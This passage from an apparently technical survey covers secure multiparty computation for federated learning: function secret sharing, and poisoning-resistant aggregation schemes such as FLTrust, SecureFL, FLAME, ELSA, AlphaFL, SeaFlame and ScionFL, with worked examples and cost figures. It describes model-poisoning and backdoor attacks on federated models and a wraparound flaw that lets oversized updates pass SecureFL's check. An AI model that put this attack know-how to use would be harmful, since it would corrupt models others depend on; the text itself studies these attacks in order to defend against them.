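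Function secret sharing instead uses a trusted dealer that prepares random material before the inputs arrive. Suppose the servers hold 19 and 18 as shares of 5, and want to know whether the shared number is non-negative. The dealer draws a random mask, say 20, and gives each server a share of it. It also writes a table with 32 entries, in which entry z is 1 if z − 20 is non-negative modulo 32. It splits every entry into two random-looking shares and gives each server one of the resulting tables.

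In the online phase, the servers add their shares of the mask to their shares of 5 and reveal only the total, 25. Each then looks up entry 25 in its own table. One might find 7 and the other 26, which add up to 33, or 1 modulo 32, meaning the number is non-negative. Neither server learns the 5, because the mask hides it, or the answer, because each has only one share of it. Real systems use compact keys, which the servers expand as needed, because a table for 64-bit numbers would be too large to store.

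With this method, Pentyala and colleagues needed three interactions for a ReLU, and their drug-screening system averaged less than 10 milliseconds per prediction on GPUs. That is far faster than the times in the table above, but their problem was much easier. They designed a small model for the task, only the drug was secret, and the linear layers needed no communication because the weights were public. The competition they won also timed only the online phase.

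The dealer may have to generate many gigabytes of keys. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reports that semi-honest inference on one query of 128 tokens uses 17.1 gigabytes of keys with BERT-Base, a fairly small language model, and 256 gigabytes with LLaMA2-7B. The servers can't reuse these keys for another query. In *FuseFSS* (2026), a system of this kind for language models, every operation uses a new mask and new keys each time the model runs, much as each multiplication uses up a Beaver triple.

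Using a dealer also means trusting another party. Rathee and colleagues called the assumption of a non-colluding third party "untenable" and designed CrypTFlow2 to work without one. In federated learning with two servers, a dealer would be a third independent operator, and that operator could run a third server instead.

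## Screening updates that no server can read

Hiding updates from the server also hides the poisoned ones. A server that can read the updates can at least reject one that is far longer than the rest or points in an unusual direction. Two servers that each hold secret shares of the updates can run the same tests without either one reading the updates, but the overhead depends heavily on the test.

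Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) point out in *FLTrust* that a single malicious client can send poisoned updates to arbitrarily manipulate the result of ordinary federated averaging. Some attackers only want the model to fail, while others plant a backdoor that makes it misbehave only on inputs they have chosen. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, describe a client that labels photographs of a 30 km/h speed limit sign as 80 km/h. The attacker can then scale up the resulting update so that it outweighs the honest ones.

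Early defences compared the updates with each other. Krum, for example, keeps only the update that is closest to its nearest neighbours. Attackers responded by crafting updates that such rules accept, and one attack raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 10% to 90%. Cao and colleagues attribute this weakness to the server having no update that it knows to be honest.

### The FLTrust rule

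In FLTrust, the server collects a small, clean "root dataset", which can have fewer than 100 examples. For a keyboard model, the operator's employees could type the text themselves. In every round the server trains on this data as a client would, which gives it a reference update g₀. It measures how closely each client's update gᵢ points in the same direction:

cᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖)

The client's trust score is TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ), which is the ReLU function applied to the cosine similarity. The server then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score:

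g = (1 / Σ TSᵢ) × Σ TSᵢ (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ

Suppose the model has two weights and the reference is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, honest | (4, 3) | 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| 2, honest | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| 3, malicious | (−60, 80) | 100 | 0.28 | 0.28 | (−3, 4) |
| 4, malicious | (−30, −40) | 50 | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) |

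A plain average of the four updates would be (−21.5, 11.25). FLTrust gives (1.47, 3.92), which points in roughly the same direction as the reference. Client 4 has no influence, but client 3 keeps about 14% of the weight because its update partly agrees with the reference. The server leaves its own update out of the average because giving a full trust score to an update from such a small dataset would reduce the honest clients' contribution.

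Cao and colleagues also designed an attack tailored to this rule. The attacker knows every client's update and searches for the poisoned directions that push the result furthest the wrong way. With 60% of the clients malicious, a digit classifier had a 4% error rate, the same as federated averaging without an attack. They also prove a limit on the damage for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. In their experiments, FLTrust tolerated some mismatch between these distributions, but not a large one.

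### SecureFL

*Efficient, Private and Robust Federated Learning* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapts FLTrust to two servers that hold the updates as shares. In its system, SecureFL, one server is the service provider, which owns the root dataset, and the other is a separate computing server. As a baseline, the paper describes a direct translation of FLTrust in the style of ABY, with arithmetic sharing for the similarities and Boolean sharing for ReLU and for dividing by the length. That division requires a reciprocal square root, which is demanding to compute on shares.

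SecureFL avoids the division by having each client rescale its own update to length 1 before sharing it. A malicious client might not do this, so the servers check that

|⟨gᵢ, gᵢ⟩ − 1| < ε

where ε here is a small tolerance. They need the tolerance because of fixed-point rounding. With three fractional bits, an honest client would store (0.6, 0.8) as (0.625, 0.75), whose squared length is 0.95. The check takes one dot product and two comparisons per client. If a client fails, its trust score becomes zero, and neither server learns that this has happened.

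A client can pass this check with an update that is too long, because the servers compute the squared length with modular arithmetic. Suppose the modulus is 1,024 and there are three fractional bits. Squares then have six fractional bits, so a squared length of 1 is stored as 64. A client that submits (4, 1), stored as 32 and 8, gets a squared length of 1,024 + 64, which is 64 modulo 1,024, so the servers accept an update that is about four times too long. Real moduli are much larger, but a malicious client can still choose entries that wrap around unless the servers also limit the size of each entry. The proof that SecureFL resists poisoning assumes that the check is sound.

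### Preparing the similarities early

The servers can do most of the similarity computation while the clients are still training. The computing server generates its share of each update from a key agreed with the client, as in the seed-based sharing described earlier, so it can produce that share before the update exists. The service provider already knows the reference.

Suppose the reference is (2, 1) and a client's update will turn out to be (3, 1), so the servers want shares of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, modulo 32. (Whole numbers stand in for fixed-point values here.) The steps are:

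1. The service provider encrypts (2, 1) with homomorphic encryption and sends it to the computing server.
2. The computing server's share of the future update is (10, 5). It multiplies the encrypted reference by this share, which gives an encryption of 25, subtracts a random 9 and returns the encrypted result.
3. The service provider decrypts it and gets 16.
4. When the client finishes, it sends the service provider the other share, (25, 28). The service provider computes 2 × 25 + 28 = 78, which is 14, and adds 16 to get 30.

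The servers now hold 30 and 9, which add up to 39, or 7 modulo 32. They exchanged nothing after the update arrived.

The last saving comes from reusing a mask. To compute the squared length of gᵢ, the servers mask gᵢ with random numbers a and reveal gᵢ − a to each other, which takes 8 megabytes per client for a million 32-bit weights. They later multiply gᵢ by the trust score, which would normally require masking and revealing the update again. Because they already know gᵢ − a, they reveal only a masked trust score, which takes 8 bytes. Reusing the mask is safe because it hides the same update both times, but the servers must pick new masks for the next round.

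At the end, the service provider receives the weighted sum of the updates and the sum of the trust scores, but no client's individual score. If a client drops out, the computing server deletes the share it prepared for that client.

### What the SecureFL experiments measured

Hao and colleagues used CrypTFlow2's comparison protocol and software library, and ran both servers on one machine with a simulated local network. In the main tests, 100 clients trained one of three models: a logistic regression that recognises activities from phone sensors (HAR), LeNet on MNIST digits, and ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. They compared SecureFL with private versions of Krum, FLTrust, and a method based on cosine similarity between clients. Across the three models, SecureFL was 2 to 97 times faster and sent 2.5 to 129 times less data.

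Two choices affect these ratios. The published versions of some competitors reveal every client's score to pick the best clients. Hao and colleagues made them pick on shares instead, which makes privacy equal but slows the competitors down. The comparison also leaves out the work of making Beaver triples, which Hao and colleagues call a one-time task, although the servers need new triples in every round.

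The table gives the error rates with 20% malicious clients, in percent, for HAR, MNIST and CIFAR-10 in that order.

| Method | No attack | Flipped labels | Attack designed for Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 3, 4, 16 | 17, 6, 21 | 3, 10, 24 |
| Krum | 12, 10, 54 | 10, 10, 56 | 22, 90, 90 |
| FLTrust | 4, 4, 18 | 4, 4, 18 | 4, 4, 18 |
| SecureFL | 3, 4, 19 | 3, 4, 19 | 4, 4, 19 |

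SecureFL performs almost exactly like FLTrust, so the changes made for the cryptography did not visibly hurt performance. But the test was easier than the one Cao and colleagues used for FLTrust. Neither attack targets SecureFL's own aggregation rule, plants a backdoor or tries to exploit the length check.

SecureFL also needs a clean root dataset because it builds on FLTrust. Collecting one is easy for handwritten digits, but harder if the service provider lacks access to data like the clients', as may happen with rare diseases. Its privacy guarantee assumes two semi-honest servers that do not collude.

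### One comparison per client or one per weight

SecureFL needs a few comparisons per client, however large the model is. With CrypTFlow2, a 32-bit ReLU requires 3,298 bits of communication, so one ReLU for each of 100 clients takes about 41 kilobytes. The length checks and SecureFL's use of a prime modulus add to this, but the total stays well below a megabyte. Applying a ReLU to every weight of a million-weight model would take about 41 gigabytes per round for the same 100 clients.

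Many robust aggregation rules treat each weight separately. The trimmed mean, for example, sorts the clients' values for each weight, discards the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. Sorting 100 values takes at least 525 comparisons, so a million weights would need more than 190 gigabytes of traffic for the comparisons alone. Limiting every entry would close the gap in SecureFL's length check, but it would also require a test for each weight.

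Multiplications need much less communication than comparisons. For 100 clients and a million weights, computing the squared lengths of the updates in SecureFL takes about 800 megabytes, or 64 bits per weight per client. A screening rule suited to MPC therefore reduces each update to a few numbers by multiplying and adding, and compares only those numbers. It should also compare each update with one reference rather than with every other update, because 100 clients form 4,950 pairs.

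### FLAME and the cost of comparing every pair

FLAME, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, needs no root dataset but compares every pair of clients. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious and works in three steps:

- **Clustering.** The server computes the cosine distance between every two models and looks for a dense group containing more than half of them. It discards the rest.
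- **Clipping.** It measures how far each model has moved from the previous shared model, takes the median distance S, and shortens any longer update to S.
- **Noise.** It averages the remaining models and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation λS, where λ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The formula for λ comes from differential privacy, but the noise is meant to remove what remains of a backdoor. In a test with network traffic from household devices and 40 malicious clients out of 100, removing the backdoor with noise alone took a standard deviation of 0.10, which cut accuracy to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

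On CIFAR-10, one attack made the model give the attacker's chosen answer 81.9% of the time. FLAME reduced this to zero, with 91.9% accuracy compared with 92.2% without an attack. Against an attack that uses unusual images, FLAME cut the success rate from 42.8% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 79.3%.

The three steps compensate for each other's weaknesses. When malicious clients varied the amount of poisoned data to blend in with the honest ones, clustering alone failed completely, but all three steps together still removed the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues' proof of which backdoors need more noise covers only linear models, and they rely on experiments for neural networks. FLAME fails once more than half of the clients are malicious.

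Nguyen and colleagues also designed a way to run FLAME under MPC, and Yalame, a co-author, describes specialised two-party protocols for it. More recent measurements come from *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience*, Yordanov's (2025) bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. He ran FLAME between two servers with protection against a malicious one. He replaced its clustering algorithm with a simpler one, which counts how many other clients lie within a fixed distance of each client. He also built a "leaky" version, which reveals the length of every update and the cosine distance between every pair. The table shows the results for 100,000 weights.

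| Clients | Fully private | Leaky | Traffic for the pairwise cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 s, 0.38 GB | 6.0 s, 0.35 GB | 0.32 GB |
| 30 | 24.3 s, 3.05 GB | 23.4 s, 2.95 GB | 2.88 GB |
| 50 | 55.0 s, 8.29 GB | 53.1 s, 8.11 GB | 8.00 GB |

Yordanov ran both servers on one laptop with a simulated fast network. The times include generating the noise in advance, but no other preprocessing. He did not test whether the simpler clustering stops backdoors as well as the original does.

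Clustering the 50 clients took only 0.05 seconds once the servers had the distances. Computing the cosines took 41 seconds and produced nearly all the traffic, at 32 bytes per weight for each of the 2,500 ordered pairs. Only 1,225 of those pairs are distinct, so the program probably does about twice the necessary work. Reusing masks, as SecureFL does, could save far more. The servers would reveal each masked update once instead of once per pair, although they would have to prepare matching triples beforehand. At the measured rate, 100 clients with a million weights each would need about 320 gigabytes of traffic for the cosines.

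### What the servers gain from revealed statistics

For 50 clients, the leaky version saved 1.9 seconds and about 2% of the traffic. But it reveals the lengths of all the updates and the angles between them to the servers, which can then compute the distance between any two updates, see which clients have similar data, and follow these patterns from round to round. If one server colludes with a client, it can also compare that client's known update with everyone else's. Yordanov concluded that the saving was not worth the leak. That judgement could change if the cosines required less communication, because revealing the statistics removes up to 85% of the remaining traffic.

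Revealing a single score per client also reduces privacy. Hao and colleagues object that such scores can expose a client's identity or the quality of its data. For example, a hospital with unusual patients might score low in every round, and the servers could detect this pattern.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found an accidental leak in ShieldFL, a two-server scheme that compares each encrypted update with a reference. The first server adds the same random mask to the update and the reference to hide them before the second server decrypts them.

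Suppose one entry of the reference is 3, and two clients hold 5 and 7 for that entry. The first server uses the mask 20 for the first client and 9 for the second.

| Client | Masked update | Masked reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 3 + 20 = 23 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 3 + 9 = 12 | 4 |

The second server can subtract the two numbers in each row to learn the difference between every client's update and the reference in every entry. In one step of ShieldFL, the reference is the previous round's combined update, which all clients have received. If a single client passes it to the server, the server can compute 5 and 7, and every other client's complete update in the same way. SecureFL can safely reuse a mask because the mask covers one value, whereas here it covers two different ones.

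Wu and colleagues repair the scheme by multiplying the values while they are encrypted and masking only the result. One server still learns the results of these checks, such as each update's squared length. The repaired scheme also relies on a key centre that generates and distributes everyone's keys.

### Filters that also add noise

Some systems combine screening with differential privacy to limit what the finished model reveals. In *FLVoogd* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2022), each client shares the length and direction of its update separately, so the servers need not compute square roots or divide. The servers cluster the directions, once for the whole model and once for its last layer, and clip the lengths to a public limit. The limit adapts to the clients, shrinking in the next round if more updates than intended fall below it.

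The servers then reveal the average and add Gaussian noise before sending it to the clients. The noise protects clients from each other, but the servers have already seen the average without it. They also learn which clients passed the filter. The server algorithm does not check that a submitted direction has length 1, so it relies on the clustering to catch a client that cheats.

*FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider), the most recent of these systems, adds the noise before anyone sees the result. Each server draws its own Laplace noise and splits it into shares, and the servers add both sets of noise to the hidden total. If one server subtracts its own noise from the result, the other server's noise remains.

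FLiPD filters clients' updates by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ. With Boolean shares, the servers can find the differing bits without communicating, but they must convert the result to arithmetic shares to count those bits. An earlier system, *FLOD*, also uses Hamming distance, but compares clients with a model trained on a root dataset, which helps it withstand a malicious majority. FLiPD drops the root dataset and instead adds up each client's distances to all the others, rejecting clients whose total lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. The servers never learn which clients they rejected, or how many.

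For 100 clients with 100,000 weights each, the servers exchange 7.00 gigabytes per round, including 6.80 for filtering. About 64% of the traffic occurs during preprocessing. Chandran and colleagues write that the filtering traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, but the traffic they report only doubles, from 3.46 to 7.00 gigabytes, between 50 and 100 clients.

Hamming distance suits updates reduced to their signs, where every bit counts equally. For m signs, the cosine similarity is 1 − 2h/m, where h is the Hamming distance. FLiPD's overhead figures, however, assume 32-bit weights. In binary, 127 and 128 differ in eight bits, while 0 and 128 differ in only one, so the Hamming distance can be large for similar updates and small for very different ones. This also affects the privacy guarantee, because Chandran and colleagues set the noise by assuming that Hamming distance equals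 the sum of the absolute differences, which is true only for binary inputs. With 32-bit weights, one client could change the total by much more than the noise allows for.

The filter also performed poorly in accuracy tests, which ran the method without encryption and with 20% of the clients malicious. When those clients flipped labels on MNIST, FLiPD reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for plain averaging and 84.4% for FLTrust. FLiPD reached 89.6% against an attack that scales up poisoned updates, but plain averaging reached 90.7%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor measure of such an attack's success, because a backdoored model is supposed to behave normally on them.

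## What the protocols cost and how newer designs reduce it

Two servers can add up hidden updates with very little traffic, but screening the same updates for poisoning can require gigabytes per round. Most of the difference comes from the number of clients (n), the number of weights (d) and the connection speed.

### Estimating the time for one round

A round with two servers takes roughly

time ≈ U / b + S / c + I × r + computation

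U is the amount each client uploads and b is the client's upload speed. S is the traffic between the servers and c is the speed of their connection. I is the number of interactions, and r is the time for a message and its reply. Preprocessing adds its own traffic and computation, but delays the round only if the servers haven't finished it when the updates arrive.

Clients upload in parallel, so U depends on d but not on n. With additive sharing and a seed, a client sends 4d bytes for 32-bit entries. S depends on what the servers compute. The table gives estimates for two semi-honest servers, with n = 100 and d = 1 million as the example. The preprocessing column assumes the servers make Beaver triples by oblivious transfer, as in ABY, at 1,152 bytes per triple.

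| Task | After the updates arrive | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all updates | 8d bytes, or 8 MB | None |
| Squared length of every update | 8nd bytes, or 800 MB | 1,152nd bytes, or 115 GB |
| Dot product of every pair of updates | 8nd bytes, or 800 MB | 576n(n − 1)d bytes, or 5.7 TB |
| One ReLU per client | 412n bytes, or 41 KB | Included |
| One ReLU per weight of every client | 412nd bytes, or 41 GB | Included |

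The traffic for the sum doesn't grow with the number of clients, because each server adds up its shares before sending anything. The squared lengths need 144 times as much traffic in preprocessing as afterwards. A protocol designed for squares could roughly halve the 115 GB, because a square needs one cross term computed under encryption instead of the two needed for a general product. Most newer designs try to reduce this preprocessing.

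The number of interactions hardly depends on n or d, because the servers can process all the clients and weights in parallel. Twenty interactions between Europe and the United States, at 80 milliseconds each, take 1.6 seconds, long enough for a connection of 1 gigabit per second to carry 200 MB. For models with millions of weights, the amount of data sent therefore usually matters more than the distance between the servers.

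### What SAFEFL measured

Gehlhar and colleagues built SAFEFL to test how practical robust aggregation is under MPC. They first tested 14 aggregation rules against seven attacks without cryptography, using the HAR activity data and 30 clients, six of them malicious. Plain averaging reached 97% accuracy with no attack but only 69% under the strongest attack. Three rules never fell below 92%: FLTrust, FLAME, and DnC, which discards updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most. The team chose FLTrust for the MPC tests because it was the easiest of the three to compute on shares.

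Over 50 rounds with two semi-honest servers, FLTrust took 1,279.5 GB of traffic, about 16 times as much as plain averaging. Protecting FLTrust against a malicious server raised the traffic to 19,086.6 GB, and the run took 8.27 hours. With three semi-honest servers that do not collude, FLTrust took only 16.25 GB and 0.27 hours. The table shows the averages for a single round.

| Servers | Who may be corrupt | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
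|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One, semi-honest | 1.64 GB, 27 s | 25.6 GB, 47 s |
| 2 | One, malicious | 24.3 GB, 256 s | 382 GB, 595 s |
| 3 | Two, semi-honest | 2.9 GB, 40 s | 149 GB, 164 s |
| 3 | Two, malicious | 73 GB, 351 s | 1,144 GB, 1,270 s |
| 3 | One, semi-honest | 0.02 GB, 9 s | 0.33 GB, 19 s |
| 3 | One, malicious | 0.08 GB, 24 s | 1.25 GB, 35 s |

These times depend on a network of 10 gigabits per second with a delay of 1 millisecond. At 1 gigabit per second in each direction, sending 382 GB would take at least 25 minutes.

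The model was also small. HAR has 561 features per recording and six activities, so a linear classifier with biases has 561 × 6 + 6 = 3,372 weights. Thirty updates of that size, at 8 bytes per entry, total about 0.8 MB. The two semi-honest servers exchanged about 2,000 times that amount to average the updates and about 32,000 times as much to run FLTrust.

### Why a third server helps so much

Two servers need a Beaver triple for each multiplication because neither has both factors of the cross terms. Three servers can avoid this with replicated secret sharing, in which the client splits each number into three random-looking pieces and gives each server a different pair.

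Take 6 × 7 modulo 64 again. The client could split 6 into 10, 25 and 35, and 7 into 30, 12 and 29. Server A gets the first and second pieces of each number, server B the second and third, and server C the third and first. Multiplying the two sums gives nine products, and for each of them some server holds both factors:

- Server A computes 10 × 30 + 10 × 12 + 25 × 30 = 1,170, which is 18.
- Server B computes 25 × 12 + 25 × 29 + 35 × 12 = 1,445, which is 37.
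- Server C computes 35 × 29 + 35 × 30 + 10 × 29 = 2,355, which is 51.

The results add up to 106, or 42 modulo 64. Each server then masks its result and passes it to one neighbour, so every server again holds two pieces. This takes one short message per server and no triples. For a dot product, the servers can add all the terms before sending, so they still send only one number each.

However, any two servers together hold all three pieces, so they could collude to reconstruct the shared value. With ordinary additive sharing among three servers, all three would have to collude. SAFEFL reports that FLTrust with three semi-honest servers used 149 GB per round with protection against two colluding servers, compared with 0.33 GB with protection against only one corrupt server.

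### Why plain averaging sent gigabytes

By the cost model, two servers adding up updates of 3,372 weights should exchange about 54 KB, not 1.64 GB. The difference probably comes from how MP-SPDZ, the software that SAFEFL uses, takes in outside data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (Yuca, Internò and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The servers create a shared random mask and reveal it to the client, which sends back its number with the mask added instead of splitting the number into shares.

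Suppose the client holds 5 and the servers hold 30 and 22 as shares of the mask 20, modulo 32. The client learns the mask and sends 5 + 20 = 25 to both servers. Server A computes 25 − 30, which is 27, and server B computes 0 − 22, which is 10. They now hold shares of 5, since 27 + 10 = 37, which is 5 modulo 32. But the servers have to prepare a mask for every weight of every client.

This procedure has an advantage when a server may be malicious. The servers then attach an authentication tag to every shared number, and computing the tag requires a key that no single party may know. A client therefore can't compute the tag on its own, but the servers can tag their masks in advance. Tagging uses one more multiplication triple per value.

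The tags are unnecessary when the servers are semi-honest, so Yuca and colleagues changed the software to let clients split their own numbers. They tested it with three servers, a model with 1.68 million weights and two clients per round. The figures in the table include preprocessing.

| Who may be corrupt | Who makes the shares | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, semi-honest | Clients | 27 MB | 20.5 s |
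| Two servers, semi-honest | Clients | 54 MB | 25.5 s |
| One server, semi-honest | Servers | 108 MB | 1,149 s |
| Two servers, semi-honest | Servers | 31 GB | 1,370 s |
| One server, malicious | Servers | 399 MB | 1,522 s |
| Two servers, malicious | Servers | 286 GB | 6,234 s |

The sum takes up 13.5 MB at 8 bytes per weight, so 27 and 54 MB are two and four times its size, as expected if the servers exchange only shares of the sum. SAFEFL extended the same input library, so masks probably account for most of its averaging traffic too.

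Traffic accounts for only part of the delay. A fast local network can carry 108 MB in about a tenth of a second, yet the run with that much traffic took 19 minutes. The servers were small cloud machines with two virtual processors each, and they probably spent most of that time processing masks.

The test modelled a fleet of vehicles that learn to recognise traffic signs. Along with its update, each vehicle sends a list of how strongly each weight responds to its data, which helps when vehicles encounter different signs. Without MPC, a server could use this list to guess a vehicle's most common type of sign with 50 to 84% accuracy, compared with about 2% by chance. Yuca and colleagues suggest that the car manufacturer, a mobility provider and an independent company could each run one server. Searching for the smallest and largest entries on shares would be resource-intensive, so they have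 each vehicle do the final rescaling of the combined list instead.

With ten vehicles instead of two, averaging took 76 seconds when the servers were semi-honest and the clients made the shares. With protection against one malicious server, it took 97 minutes, and each extra vehicle added about nine minutes. Yuca and colleagues suggest preparing the masks while the vehicles are parked. They assume the vehicles are honest, so their system doesn't screen for poisoning.

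### ELSA: clients supply the random numbers

A client that splits its update can also make the random numbers the servers need to check it. These numbers hide the update, but the client learns nothing new from them because it already knows the update. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to screen updates by length with two servers.

To compute squares, the servers need a random number a and its square, d = a². Suppose one entry of the update is z = 5 and the client has supplied shares of a = 3 and d = 9. The servers reveal e = z − a = 2 to each other and use

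z² = d + 2ez − e² = 9 + 20 − 4 = 25

Since e is public, each server can compute its share of this without another message.

A malicious client could supply a wrong square so that a very long update passes the check. The servers therefore ask for a spare pair and use it to test the first one. Suppose the spare numbers are 4 and 16, and the servers pick a random number t = 5 after the client has sent everything. They reveal 5 × 3 − 4 = 11 and check that

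5² × 9 − 16 − 2 × 5 × 11 × 3 + 11² = 0

If the client had sent 10 instead of 9 as the square of 3, the result would be 25. The client could hide this error by also sending a wrong spare square, but only if it knew t beforehand. The servers then throw the spare pair away.

ELSA also fixes the flaw in SecureFL's length check, where an oversized entry can wrap around the modulus. Each client sends its entries as Boolean shares with a fixed number of bits, which limits how large an entry can be. The servers convert the entries to arithmetic shares by oblivious transfer, again with random material from the client. They then compare each update's squared length with a public limit and add up the updates that pass.

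A malicious server could exploit the conversion to learn a hidden bit. It could add an error to a message that the other server uses only if the bit is 1, then check whether the final total is off by that error. ELSA prevents this by having each client compute in advance every message that the servers should exchange about its update, which it can do because it chose the random numbers. The client sends both servers a short digest of these messages, and an honest server drops the client's update if the messages it receives do not match.

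This protection added 7 to 25% to the running time and almost no traffic. It protects privacy but not correctness, because a malicious server can still falsify the final total. The error doesn't depend on anyone's data, so it reveals nothing. A malicious server could also try to isolate one client by pretending that most updates had failed, so the honest server refuses to reveal a total that includes too few clients.

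In a test with 200 clients and 500,000 weights, ELSA's servers took 31 seconds and each sent 12.8 GB. Rathee and colleagues compared ELSA with RoFL, in which clients prove to a single server that their updates are within the limits. For 48 clients and 818,000 weights of 8 bits each, RoFL took 4,742 seconds and ELSA took 18.1, while total traffic was about the same.

ELSA's main drawback is its large upload. A client sends about 520 bytes per weight, mostly material for the oblivious transfers, compared with 4 bytes for a plain 32-bit share. Clients with slow connections can leave this material out and let the servers generate it, which cuts their upload by a factor of 16, or 137 if they leave out the squares as well. If 10% of clients send neither, the running time and server traffic roughly double.

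### AlphaFL: checking the total too

AlphaFL, by Jiang and colleagues, also protects the total against a malicious server, using the authentication tags described above. Suppose the hidden total is 14 and the secret key is 9. The tag is the total times the key, 126, and the servers hold shares of all three numbers. If one server changes its share so that the total becomes 15, it would also have to raise the tag by 9, to 135, to avoid detection, but it doesn't know the key.

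Like ELSA, AlphaFL limits the size of each entry and the Euclidean length of each update. It can also compute the length limit from the clients' updates, in which case the servers learn neither the limit nor which clients failed the check.

AlphaFL took 25 to 79% longer than ELSA in tests with 10 to 40 clients and up to 300,000 weights, and sent slightly less data. These measurements favour AlphaFL because they leave out preprocessing, in which its servers must create 32 shared random bits per weight for every client, or 128 million bits for 40 clients and 100,000 weights. ELSA's servers have little to prepare because the clients supply the material.

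The other condition is that no client colludes with a server. In this faster version, each client needs the key to tag its own update, so a single client could let the server forge the total by passing on the key. Jiang and colleagues also built a version that withstands such collusion. For 40 clients and 300,000 weights, it took 338 seconds and sent 387 GB, compared with 12 seconds and 9.9 GB for ELSA. About 96% of the time and traffic for client inputs went into a protocol related to oblivious transfer, which computes the tags without revealing the key to the client. ELSA protects the clients' privacy even against collusion, but it does not protect the total from tampering.

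### SeaFlame: less traffic, more computation

In ELSA, each client shares the entries of its update bit by bit, so the protocol needs an oblivious transfer for every bit of every entry. In *SeaFlame* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), clients instead share each entry as a whole number modulo a prime of about 32 bits, so every entry must be smaller than the prime. But the servers need a larger modulus to compute squared lengths and totals, so they must convert the shares.

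Conversion is difficult because neither server can compute from its own share alone whether the two shares wrapped around, meaning that their sum reached the modulus. With the prime 31, the shares 27 and 25 add up to 52, which stands for 21. If the servers reused these shares with a larger modulus, they would get 52 instead of 21. They need to subtract 31, but only when the shares have wrapped.

SeaFlame requires every entry to lie in the upper half of the range, which clients can arrange by adding a constant. The two shares of such an entry have wrapped exactly when both are in the upper half. For example, the shares 27 and 25 have wrapped, but 3 and 18, which also stand for 21, have not, because only 18 is in the upper half. Each server knows which half its own share is in, so the servers can check for wrapping with a single AND, which takes one oblivious transfer per entry instead of 32.

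Tang and colleagues compared the two systems with 100 clients and a million weights, without a limit on bandwidth.

| | ELSA | SeaFlame |
|---|---|---|
| Upload per client | 523 MB | 50 MB |
| Sent by each server | 16.0 GB | 2.7 GB |
| Server time | 50 s | 96 s |

SeaFlame is slower because arithmetic modulo a prime takes processors longer than bit operations. Tang and colleagues also tested slower connections, which they give as 100 megabits per second for clients and 1 gigabit per second for servers. On these connections, the servers took 72 seconds with ELSA and 94 with SeaFlame. But a client would need about 42 seconds to upload 523 MB at 100 megabits per second, and the reported time is 6.4 seconds. The figures fit a speed in megabytes per second instead, which is eight times as fast.

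At 1 gigabit per second, sending the servers' data would take about 128 seconds for ELSA and 21 for SeaFlame. If the servers don't compute and send data at the same time, the totals would be about 178 seconds for ELSA and 117 for SeaFlame. By the same estimate, the two systems would take equally long at a little over 2 gigabits per second.

ELSA, AlphaFL and SeaFlame check only the length of each update, so unlike FLTrust, they accept a poisoned update of normal length whatever its direction.

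### ScionFL: adding up one-bit updates

Quantisation on its own gave clients little privacy, but it can shorten the messages when MPC provides the privacy. In *ScionFL* (Ben-Itzhak, Möllering and colleagues, 2022), a client sends one bit per weight, plus the smallest and largest entries of its update. Each bit stands for one of these two values, and the client picks it at random, much as in QSGD, so that the rounding errors average out.

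The client splits each bit into Boolean shares. Server B can generate its shares from a seed, so the client uploads one bit per weight, the same as it would without protection. If the client sent arithmetic shares, each would need about 10 bits per weight for 500 clients, because it must be long enough to hold the sum. SecAgg's masked updates are longer than the originals for the same reason.

The servers have more work to do because the value of a client's bit depends on the range between that client's smallest and largest entries. The exact sum therefore requires a multiplication of hidden values for every weight of every client. ScionFL can approximate the result by adding up the bits and the ranges separately and then multiplying the two averages, which takes one multiplication per weight regardless of the number of clients.

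If three clients send 1, 0 and 1 for a weight, their ranges are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and each client's smallest entry is 0, the exact average is (0.2 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 0.17. The approximation multiplies the average bit by the average range, which gives 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2. Clients can reduce such errors by transforming their updates before quantising them, for example with a random rotation like the one Gboard's phones use. In simulations with these transformations, the approximation was about as accurate as the exact calculation. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues have not proved that the approximation is correct on average.

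In a test with LeNet on MNIST and 500 clients per round, traffic between the servers fell from 16.14 GB for a straightforward MPC protocol to 0.94 GB. Accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 98.71%, compared with 99.04%. Most of the remaining traffic comes from converting the bits to arithmetic shares. The servers can do most of this conversion in preprocessing, but its traffic still grows with n × d.

ScionFL assumes semi-honest servers, but the updates stay private as long as at least one server keeps its data to itself. It also includes a filter against attacks meant to ruin the model's accuracy. The filter estimates lengths and angles directly from the quantised updates, so the servers don't have to expand them first.

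### Phones, hospitals and models with billions of weights

Upload size often determines which design a client can use. The table uses the published sizes to estimate upload times for a million weights at 10 megabits per second. PINE, a 2024 system that Tang and colleagues compare with their own, relies on proofs that clients attach to their shares. The AlphaFL estimate is for the version without collusion.

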